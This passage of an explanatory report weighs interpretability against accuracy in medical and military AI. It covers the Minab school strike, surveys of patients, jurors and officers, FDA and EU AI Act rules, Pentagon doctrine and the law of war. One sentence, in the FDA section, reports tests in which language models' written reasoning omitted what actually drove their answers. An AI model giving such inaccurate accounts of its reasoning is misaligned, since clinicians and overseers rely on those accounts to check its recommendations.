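| --- | --- | --- |
| Central Command derived the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data | Unnamed people briefed on early findings | Military Times, citing CNN |
| An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system with no link to the main targeting database | Unnamed officials familiar with the investigation | The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg |
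| Some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence | Unnamed officials involved in the investigation | Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg |
| Palantir is not responsible for the underlying data, and no evidence shows that its software was at fault | Palantir | Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg |
| People, not AI, were to blame | Former military officials | Military Times, citing Semafor |

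These claims could all be true if the database still listed the school as a military site, the staff assumed that the software would catch such errors, and it did not. The third claim is about people's reliance on a tool, not about a wrong output from it. The New Indian Express notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. None of these officials has said publicly whether Claude ranked the site or drafted a justification for hitting it.

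The officials also blamed cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians and the short time available to finalise targets, which they attributed to the administration's order for an overwhelming first assault. An investigator would have trouble separating these causes. With more time or more staff, someone might have looked at recent images and noticed the playground.

An interpretable model would probably not have prevented the strike. If the database lists a school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, a readable points score will treat it as one, just as a deep network will. A display that showed the age of each record and when someone last checked it might have helped more. After the attack, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to a source quoted by Bloomberg. This suggests that such checks were possible, but not that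 anyone had promised them to the staff before the war.

Other inquiries do not settle the role of AI either. A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in the Minab strike and one other. That finding does not depend on whether a model took part. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a CNN report that the military had also delayed a separate review of the intelligence.

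Even Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the armed forces, seems not to know whether AI was involved in targeting during the war. ABNA24's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI* quotes her as saying there was "no reason to believe" that it was, but that she needed to know for a fact. ABNA24 is an Iranian outlet and the quotation is second-hand. Taken literally, the remark is hard to reconcile with Cooper's statement that his staff used AI.

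### The September hearing on targeting speed

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. None represented the Defense Department, so their testimony is informed criticism by named people rather than evidence from those who ran the campaign.

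The witnesses' warning is consistent with what Cooper said. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also had the final authority, but they had only a minute to decide and were shown a misleading symbol. The value of human review depends on how often people reject bad recommendations in the time they have. Central Command could measure this from its own records and from exercises that mix false targets with real ones. If reviewers approved most of the false targets, their approval would be a formality, but if they caught nearly all of them, the critics' main worry would be much weaker, at least at the pace of the exercise.

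Critics also have to answer the military argument for speed, which is that delay can kill people too. A mobile missile launcher may survive because a review took an hour, and then kill people. A Patriot crew may die if it waits to see whether a real missile will change course. The argument is weaker for a building that has stood in the same place for years, such as the school in Minab, which would still have been there the next day.

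### Why this evidence is weaker than medicine's

In the Swedish mammography trial, doctors were likely to later find and record any cancer that the software had missed. After an air strike, an army may never learn who was in the building, and it learns even less about enemies its software overlooked, since they appear in no record. The Patriot case is so well documented because the victims were British and American, their names were known at once, and their own governments had reason to investigate. Errors that kill foreign civilians are less well documented, so the documented cases are not a representative sample.

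There is also no comparison group, because no one fought the same campaign against Iran without Maven. The number of civilian deaths therefore cannot show whether the system increased or reduced them. The faster pace may have meant less care with each target, but better organised intelligence may have spared some people whom tired analysts would have misidentified. Armies cannot run a controlled comparison in a war, but they could run one in exercises by randomly assigning analysts to work with or without a tool on vehicles whose identity the organisers know. The comparison of Maven with human analysts shows that the US Army can make such measurements.

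The results of even a good exercise go out of date, because an enemy who learns how a system works will try to defeat it. *Four Battlegrounds* (Scharre, 2023) describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a system to detect approaching people, using US marines who walked around in front of it. On the seventh day the marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed up as a fir tree. An army at war cannot expect last year's test result to remain roughly valid, as a hospital can if its equipment and patients stay the same.

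The results are often classified as well. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, calls the combination a double black box in her 2025 book of that name. The inner box is the model, and the outer box is the national security secrecy that keeps legislators, courts and the public from seeing how the government uses it. Deeks worries that they will be unable to judge whether officials act lawfully and competently, have good reasons for their actions and answer for their mistakes.

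The model's opacity and the military's secrecy make each other worse. Independent researchers with the skill to audit a model usually have no clearance, and legislators with clearance usually lack the skill. Outsiders checked Epic's sepsis model by comparing its alerts with diagnoses, but they cannot do the same for a targeting model because the military keeps secret both what the model flagged and what was actually there. Publishing the model's code would do little to fix this if the government still withheld those records.

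Some of the missing results may not exist even in classified records. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The office surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 military AI projects under development, including tools that identify targets. Six of the 10 officials said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system once it was in use, although the Pentagon's guidelines call for it. Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. But the answers came from the people building the systems, and if nobody monitors a system in use, even an inquiry with full clearance will have few records to examine.

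## What patients, clinicians, soldiers and the public say they would accept

Researchers have to ask people how much accuracy they would give up to get an explanation, because even a complete record of a system's errors would not show this. The answers depend heavily on the question. Most people say they want explanations. When the explainable system is clearly less accurate, most choose the more accurate one for medical decisions, but not for every kind of decision. Researchers know much less about what soldiers would choose.

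### Two citizens' juries

A citizens' jury is a small group of ordinary people, chosen to resemble the population, who hear evidence on a policy question for several days and then vote. In February 2019, juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if this makes the decisions less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) reports the results.

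Each jury had 18 members, who sat for five days and were each paid £500. The organisers chose them from 451 applicants to resemble the English population in age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and to match the results of an earlier survey on how comfortable people were with automated decisions. The jurors questioned expert witnesses, some neutral and some arguing for a position. They then discussed four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants and predicting whether offenders would reoffend.

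For each use, the 36 jurors chose between three systems. The first followed explicit rules and could explain its decisions fully, but was less accurate than a human expert. The second, a random forest, was as accurate as an expert and could show which factors mattered but not how. The third, a deep network, was more accurate than an expert but could not explain its decisions. The jurors voted as follows.

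| System | Stroke | Kidney | Job applicants | Criminal justice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full explanation, below expert accuracy | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| Partial explanation, expert accuracy | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| No explanation, above expert accuracy | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the medical cases, jurors thought accuracy would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They also noted that doctors do not usually explain how they diagnosed a stroke, so patients would lose little without an explanation. In recruitment, they doubted there was one best person for a job, which made accuracy less important. They also thought rejected applicants could use an explanation to do better next time. In criminal justice, they worried about biased data and thought reasons might help offenders change. A few thought instead that an opaque system would remove the prejudices of individual officers.

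The kidney vote challenges the view of Rueda and colleagues that a patient who loses her place on a transplant list is entitled to ask why. Jurors in Coventry compared a match to a lottery win, where "you just need to know that you won". But that comparison covers only the patient who gets the kidney. A patient who doesn't get one is more like the rejected job applicant, and she too might want to know how to improve her chances. The vote might have been closer if the discussion had centred on her.

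The witnesses may also have influenced the result. In the medical cases, jurors heard from a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other two, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them. Most jurors had applied to take part through a job website, so many were probably looking for work and could easily imagine wanting feedback after a rejection. 36 people are also too few for precise percentages. On recruitment, the Manchester jury split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle one.

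### When explanation costs accuracy

Larger samples also show a preference for accuracy, but a weaker one. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. The researchers first asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how important it was that people could understand an AI system's decisions even if it performed accurately. The average rating was 3.7 in both countries. In an earlier American sample, parole decisions received the highest ratings and organising photographs the lowest. Ratings in that sample did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only recommended one.

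For five uses, including the allocation of vaccines and the review of insurance claims, the researchers then varied how much the decision mattered to the people affected (the stakes) and whether the resource was scarce. High stakes raised the importance of explanation by about a third of a standard deviation, and scarcity by about a fifth.

In the next studies, people had to trade explanation against accuracy by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". The average answer was on the accurate side, and it moved further that way when the stakes were high or the resource was scarce. So people gave up the most explanation in the cases where they had rated it most important. These findings are compatible, because someone whose life depends on a decision may want both accuracy and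 explanation more than usual, but fear a mistake most of all.

The preference was modest, however. Among 1,344 Americans in the largest study, the average answer was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint, so a large minority of answers probably favoured explanation. The effects of stakes and scarcity were very small when each person saw only one version of each case. The slider was also biased towards accuracy, because a perfectly accurate system is useful without an explanation, while a system that is never accurate is of little use even with a good one. Nussberger and colleagues add that they had defined accuracy in terms of mistakes, which may have made people value it more.

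They worry about "intellectual debt", the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's term for what people build up when they use answers they do not understand. In a hospital, for example, one opaque system might diagnose patients while another decides which of them get a scarce treatment, and nobody could predict how the first system's errors would affect the second. The slider results suggest that people are most willing to rely on answers they do not understand in situations where doing so could cause the most harm.

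### Surveys of patients and clinicians

Most hospital patients seem to prefer an AI diagnosis they can understand to a more accurate one they can't. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. Asked what they would prefer if an AI made a diagnosis, about 70% chose "A high degree of accuracy, the decision path is clearly comprehensible", and 30% chose "A higher accuracy, the decision path however, is not comprehensible". The share choosing the comprehensible option ranged from 63% in Asia to 81% in South America.

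Busch and colleagues conclude that patients want explainable AI even if it is somewhat less accurate. However, the survey question described both options as having good accuracy and did not specify how much more accurate the opaque system was. The sample was also limited to people who agreed to fill in a form at the hospital, and 72% of them said they knew little or nothing about AI.

The survey has an advantage over Hinton's question about the AI surgeon because many of its patients were ill, whereas Hinton asked readers to imagine having cancer. Half of the patients in very good health said they would trust a highly accurate AI to make a vital decision for them, compared with 26% of those in very poor health. Only 196 patients were in very poor health, and Busch and colleagues suggest that depression or bad experiences of health care could explain some of their distrust. Still, healthy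 people may be poor judges of what they would accept when ill.

When asked about errors, 47% of patients preferred an AI that rarely missed a diagnosis but often raised false alarms, and 36% preferred the reverse. A hospital can often act on this preference as easily with an opaque model as with an interpretable one, by changing the score at which the model raises an alert.

Another survey found that explanation mattered more to patients than accuracy, even when they had to weigh the two. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a conjoint survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, in which dermatology patients judged AI systems that differed in several features at once. The researchers then calculated from the patients' answers how much each feature counted. Explainability received 26.6% of the total weight and diagnostic accuracy 20.6%. About 42% of the patients said they would not rely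 on a system if neither they nor their doctor could trace its decisions.

Researchers usually calculate these weights as follows:

weight of a feature = (value of its best level − value of its worst level) / (sum of these differences for all features)

The 20.6% weight therefore depends on which accuracy levels the survey offers, and is not a general measure of how much patients care about accuracy. Accuracy will seem unimportant if the systems range from 90% to 92% accurate, but the same patients will give it much more weight if the range is 60% to 95%.

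Doctors say they want explanations too. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 doctors preferred explainable AI, but nobody had asked them to give up any accuracy for it. Doctors also disagree about which explanations are good. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), clinicians rated three methods, including SHAP, on how easy the explanations were to understand and act on. No pair of clinicians reached a kappa of 0.4 for any method, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. A hospital that adds explanations at its doctors' request may therefore satisfy only some of the doctors.

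Clinicians interviewed about software that reads heart tracings were also divided on whether their patients would prefer explainable AI, according to *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025). They generally agreed that patients want accurate systems and a clinician who takes responsibility for the outcome. One said that explaining things to patients usually made them more anxious, the reverse of what Chan expects. These are clinicians' impressions, though, and most of the patients Busch and colleagues surveyed said they wanted a diagnosis they could follow.

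### Why the answers change

A patient's answer can depend on what the question says about accuracy, even if her preferences stay the same. Suppose she would give up to three percentage points of accuracy for an explanation. If a researcher asks whether she wants explainable AI and does not mention accuracy, she says yes. If the researcher says the opaque system is "more accurate" but not by how much, she may imagine a difference of a point or two and still choose the explanation. If she is told the difference is ten points, she chooses the opaque system. The published results follow this pattern.

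| Who answered | Information about the opaque system's accuracy | Share preferring some explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 170 doctors | None | 88% |
| Hospital patients in 43 countries | Higher, by an unstated amount | 70% |
| 36 jurors, stroke | Above expert level, against expert level or below | 14% |
| 36 jurors, kidney | Above expert level, against expert level or below | 8% |

The groups also differ in how much they were told, since the jurors heard evidence for five days and the patients filled in a form. Nussberger and colleagues offer a fairer comparison because they asked similar people both kinds of question about the same five uses of AI. People rated explanation as more than moderately important even for an AI that was 90% accurate, but they leaned towards accuracy when they used a slider to trade one against the other.

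The juries also faced a starker choice than many hospitals do, because the only fully explainable system was worse than a human expert. In the comparisons on tables of hospital data, good interpretable models usually lost little or no accuracy. The votes do not show whether the jurors would have rejected an interpretable model with so small a loss. A hospital could find out by asking its patients about accuracy gaps of one, two, five and ten points, each stated as a number of missed diagnoses.

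### What soldiers and officers say

Few researchers have asked military personnel such questions. According to the Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify*, earlier studies of Australian and Korean soldiers mostly described their attitudes to AI and did not specifically address trust.

The best study so far, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real AI system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. It also reports that adding explanations reduced the aversion and led people to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully. A commenter on the blog says that the experiments compared advice from AI and from human analysts,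 and that the explanations consisted of three pieces of source data.

This seems to conflict with the anonymous officers' accounts of Lavender, in which one described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving it. Both could be true, because participants in an experiment know they are being studied and don't have a commander waiting for more targets. Quick approval may also reflect orders rather than trust. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that American officers can approve such systems without trusting them.

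It is also unclear whether reducing aversion is good. Explanations save lives if they lead soldiers to accept more correct recommendations and reject more wrong ones, but they could lead to more mistaken strikes if soldiers accept more recommendations whether right or wrong.

American officers' trust seems to depend strongly on results. Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 for *AI, trust, and the war room*. Each officer rated fictional AI systems used in a large war against a powerful enemy. The systems varied in nine features, and the table shows how much four of those features changed average trust on a scale from 0 to 1.

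| Change in the system | Change in trust |
| --- | --- |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of control shared with a person | −0.09 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths instead of 0–2 | −0.31 |

Lushenko did not vary whether officers could understand the system, so his survey can't show what they would give up for an explanation. The officers also knew how many civilians each system would kill, which nobody knows before using a real one. An officer who would trust a system that kills few civilians still needs a way to predict those deaths, and test results or an understanding of the system might provide one.

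*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that West Point cadets relied on algorithms more appropriately than similar members of the public, though fewer than half of those invited took part. Lushenko cites research by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, who found that Americans' support for fully autonomous weapons depended mostly on how prone the weapons were to error. Misidentified targets reduced support the most.

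### Consent and legitimacy

Public support cannot show that a hospital or an army is right to use a black box, partly because people who answer a survey take its accuracy figures as given. The jurors preferred an opaque stroke system because the organisers told them it was better than an expert. Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model also had reassuring figures, but data from Michigan's patients showed that these were too high. If the accuracy figure is wrong, people's agreement to a system is little reason to use it.

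Survey respondents may also not be the people at risk. One officer in Lushenko's survey was willing to accept civilian deaths if the system saved at least as many American soldiers. Civilians near the target might disagree, and officers cannot consent for them. In medicine, a majority's preference for accuracy likewise does not mean that a patient who wants an explanation has agreed to go without one.

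People's stated preferences are more relevant to consent. If seven in ten patients prefer a diagnosis they can follow, a doctor should not assume that her patient is indifferent. She has good reason to tell the patient when nobody can explain the model's output. The patient can then ask for a second opinion or decline. This does not work for allocating kidneys, because one system ranks everybody and a patient who refused it might have to leave the list.

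Such decisions need legitimacy, meaning that even those who lose have reason to accept the decision-maker's authority. A vote by citizens who have heard the evidence adds legitimacy, but losing patients still need a way to appeal. The juries' findings informed guidance from the Alan Turing Institute and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees information rights. Van der Veer and colleagues argue that policy should vary between fields rather than give everyone a right to an explanation in all circumstances.

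Officials also have to be honest about whether a system really is opaque, because people who would give up an explanation in return for accuracy have not agreed to give it up when accuracy doesn't improve. Nussberger and colleagues recall a case in which officials blamed a "very complex algorithm" for a COVID-19 vaccine allocation that put administrators ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm turned out to be a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

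## What medical regulators, armed forces and the law of war require

Few rules forbid a hospital or an army to use a black box. American law exempts some medical software from review if doctors can check the basis of its advice, and requires a regulator to review much of the rest. European law will require both information for users and evidence of accuracy. Military policies require an "appropriate" level of understanding. The law of war does not mention explanations of software, but one of its rules seems hard for a commander to satisfy without being able to give reasons.

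### The American test of independent review

The FDA regulates software as a medical device if it is for diagnosing or treating disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted decision-support software that meets four conditions. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal from a laboratory instrument or monitor. It must work from medical information of the kind doctors discuss with each other or with patients. It must support a health professional's decision, not replace it. Its developer must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the software that the FDA regulates "device" software and the exempt software "non-device" software.

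The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the fourth condition. This guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in other ways. The FDA recommends that they state who should use the software and for which patients, what information it needs, how they built and validated it, and how well it performed in clinical studies. They should also describe the data, so that a doctor can judge whether her own patients are similar. For each patient, the software should point out anything that might weaken the recommendation, such as a missing test result.

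A doctor need not be able to follow the calculation. The developer may summarise the method in plain language, and the FDA lists machine learning among the acceptable methods. But one of the agency's examples suggests that test results alone are not enough. In it, a program reads a patient's record and her latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and published a summary of its performance, and the doctor has plenty of time. It still fails, for three reasons. The developers do not adequately disclose which information it considers. They give no details of how independent the validation data were, or of the mix of sites, breast densities and ethnic groups. The doctor also cannot learn "the key variables that influenced the recommendations".

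Methods like SHAP produce a list of key variables, but the FDA does not specify how faithful such a list must be to the model. If a surrogate model lists oxygen when the network responded to the type of X-ray machine, it gives the doctor the wrong variable to review.

The FDA does not think software for urgent decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the professional probably won't have time for a review and automation bias increases under pressure. A sepsis alarm is therefore a device even if it uses a published five-line score. On this reading, Epic could not have gained an exemption for its first sepsis model by publishing the weights. The experiments on the prices of flats support the FDA's caution, since people who could read the whole model still followed its worst prediction.

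| Software in the FDA's examples | Deciding point | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lists treatments for kidney failure and shows how the patient matches published guidelines | The doctor has time and can check each match | Not a device |
| Suggests follow-up after a mammogram without disclosing its key variables | The doctor cannot review the basis | Device |
| Raises an alarm for sepsis | The doctor has no time to review the basis | Device |
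| Highlights abnormalities in a scan | It analyses an image | Device |

The last row means that software that reads images counts as a device even if it is interpretable. AsymMirai shows the radiologist where the two breasts differ, but under this test it is still a device, like the black box it imitates.

The FDA has left open when a decision counts as time-critical, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The agency does not intend to enforce device rules against software that predicts future heart disease from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. The 2022 guidance covered urgency under the third condition. The revised guidance moved it to the fourth, which Covington thinks changed little in practice.

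The FDA was more lenient about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list, and will not enforce device rules against it if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. A single suggestion is convenient for doctors, but it is probably easier to accept without thinking than a list of five. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency issued the revised guidance on 6 January without inviting public comment, which they call unusual for changes of this size. The FDA published a slightly corrected version on 29 January.

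Software that fails the test can still reach hospitals. The FDA treats it as a device and can require evidence before it goes on sale, unless it is exempt as low-risk. The amount of evidence varies. The maker of IDx-DR ran a trial in ten clinics, but the makers of many later products only have to show substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, which may not require a new trial in patients.

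American law therefore treats review by the doctor and review by the FDA as alternatives. That is a sensible compromise between Rudin and London, but a points score that any doctor can follow may still predict badly. If it meets the four conditions, the FDA will not check its accuracy before hospitals use it. The exemption covers only software for professionals, so a program that gives the same advice directly to patients counts as a device.

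Language models are harder to classify. Suppose a tool like AI Consult, which the Nairobi clinics used, reads a clinician's notes and recommends a drug. If it also shows her a relevant guideline passage, she can check whether the passage fits the patient. If it offers only its own written reasoning, it is debatable whether that counts as the "basis" for the recommendation, because in Anthropic's tests models' written reasoning often omitted what had led to the answer.

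### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets both transparency and testing requirements for high-risk systems. It classes medical software as high-risk if European device law requires an outside body to assess it, as that law does for most diagnostic software.

Article 13 requires enough transparency for the organisation using the system, such as a hospital, to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The developer must supply instructions that cover accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's capacities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness.

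"Interpret" can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, a radiologist who sees that the Swedish screening software gave a mammogram a score of 10 needs to know only what 10 means, for example what share of women with that score turn out to have cancer. On the broad reading, she also needs to know why this mammogram received it. The Act requires developers to describe a system's ability to explain its outputs only "where applicable". This favours the narrow reading, because lawmakers probably wouldn't have added those words if every output needed an explanation. A black box with good documentation could then comply, though courts have not yet settled the question.

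Article 86 goes further for some decisions. If an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly harms someone's health, safety or rights, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the sensitive uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as deciding who is eligible for public healthcare services and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It does not cover software that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. A patient whom a public body refuses a service could therefore demand an explanation, but Article 86 would not give that right to a patient whose retinal photograph a program misread. This distinction roughly matches Rueda and colleagues' argument that patients who lose out when scarce treatment is allocated are entitled to reasons.

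Hospitals do not yet have to comply with the AI Act's high-risk duties. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, European device law still requires manufacturers to provide clinical evidence.

The Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A European army can therefore buy a targeting system without meeting any of these requirements, but must instead follow its own policies and the law of war.

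### How much understanding armed forces require

Four Western policies address the question, and all of them use the word "appropriate" or "appropriately".

| Policy | Central wording | Who needs to understand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons (2023) | "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | Commanders and operators exercise the judgment; relevant staff must be able to audit and explain the technology |
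| US principle of traceability (2020) | "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods" | Relevant personnel |
| NATO principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | "appropriately understandable and transparent" | Not specified, but NATO or its members must assess and validate systems |
| British principle of understanding (2022), which the directive JSP 936 (2024) puts into practice | "appropriately understood by relevant individuals" | Depends on the person's role |

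None of these policies clearly entitles an operator to a reason for each output. The engineer who maintains a system and the auditor who approves it could together satisfy the American principle, even if the soldier using the system sees only a symbol on a screen. Traceability often means keeping good records. In an August 2026 instruction on software development, which does not cover weapons as such, the Pentagon told teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Such records help an investigator find out which version failed but do not show why.

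The British policy accepts more openly than the others that some machine-learning systems are difficult to explain fully. It requires that people can audit either the system or its outputs well enough to satisfy those accountable for the system. This is close to Durán and Jongsma's view that evidence of reliability can justify trust. The policy also expects users to know where a system should not be used and how it can fail, which the Patriot crew in 2003 had not been taught.

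The American directive relies on testing and on review by senior officials. Developers must test weapons in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the armed forces use them. SOFREP's *DOD on Killer AI Robots* notes that the deputy secretary can waive both reviews in urgent cases. Human-supervised defences that protect a base or ship against sudden attack are exempt from these reviews. An official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

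### What the Pentagon changed in 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and told it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no revised directive appears to be public, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force.

The memorandum requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It does not mention explainability or traceability, but it does not cancel the 2020 principles by name. None of its four terms requires anyone to know why a system produced an output. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor a system's operation and results and correct them. An operator who sees a drone turn towards a village and calls it back has control over it, even if nobody can explain the turn. This kind of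 control works less well for a program that ranks targets, because an army may not find out for months, if ever, who was in a building it hit.

Robustness may be the most demanding term. The memorandum defines it as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testers cannot try everything an enemy will think of, so the Pentagon's engineers may need explanations even though the memorandum does not require them.

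Senator Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He was concerned that a rapid revision could endanger American and allied troops, and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risk if it shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgment (Gallego, 2026). For an opaque system, shorter testing would be the more serious of these changes, because commanders have to rely mostly on test results.

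The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without publishing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and its report appears in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas today people initiate the actions. The chapter also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply describes current practice, so it is compatible with a chapter about a possible future. But a person who monitors has less opportunity to ask for reasons than one who must approve each strike.

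Hegseth also announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The command is still a concept, with a target date of October 2027. The office preparing it will try buying autonomous systems in a way that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports.

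### What the law of war asks of a commander

The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, is the main treaty on the conduct of attacks. The United States has not joined it but accepts many of its rules as customary law. Four of these rules matter most for opaque systems, and they differ in how far evidence of reliability can satisfy them.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian and to presume that a building such as a school or a house is not in military use. It does not require the attacker's evidence to take any particular form, so an opaque classifier with a well-measured error rate could supply part of it. However, the error rate has to fit the place, because the share of flags that are correct (the positive predictive value) falls where military targets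 are rare. Suppose a classifier detects 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 5% of civilian ones. On a road near the front where half the trucks are military, 95% of its flags are right, but in a town where only 2% are military, only 28% are. A commander in the town who relied on the classifier alone would usually be attacking civilians.

She could still attack lawfully if other evidence identified the truck, such as video of soldiers unloading rockets from it. She needs reasons to believe that this truck is military, but they do not have to come from the classifier. The law is vague about how strong those reasons must be. The Protocol gives no percentage, and Britain declared when it ratified it that only substantial doubt counts.

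Proportionality forbids an attack that may be expected to harm civilians excessively in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. A black box can help estimate the civilian harm in this comparison. If a program estimates how many people are in a building, for example, investigators can compare its estimates with later counts and learn how far to trust it.

Whether civilian harm was "excessive" cannot be checked in this way. Nobody can look up afterwards whether five civilian deaths were too many for one rocket launcher, so a program that outputs "proportionate" cannot be scored against correct answers. Developers could compare its outputs with the judgments of experienced officers, but that would measure agreement, and officers disagree. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, in its 2003 judgment of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked whether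 a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive casualties. A commander answers that question by stating what she knew and how she weighed it, and cannot answer it by saying that the system is usually right. Of the four rules, this one most clearly requires reasons for the individual decision, and those reasons have to be a person's own. A justification drafted by a language model, like those Claude reportedly wrote during the Iran campaign, can remind her of a consideration, but she still has to do the weighing herself.

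Under the duty to take precautions, attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, so a crew with one minute to decide has to do much less than a staff that has known about a building for years. If a system can show how old the record behind a target is, checking takes seconds, and a planner who did not check would struggle to claim that she had done everything feasible.

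As in London's argument, the duty to minimise harm also favours a black box if realistic tests show that it makes fewer mistakes than the transparent alternative.

Before a new weapon is used in any attack, Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state to determine whether its use would break the law in some or all circumstances. The United States reviews new weapons under its own policy. A reviewer assesses the weapon's expected effects in general, not a particular output, so good test results are the natural evidence. But the reviewer must also say in which circumstances those results apply. This is difficult for a weapon that relies on a deep network, because a small change of season or sensor may affect the weapon's behavior in ways that nobody can predict from the design.

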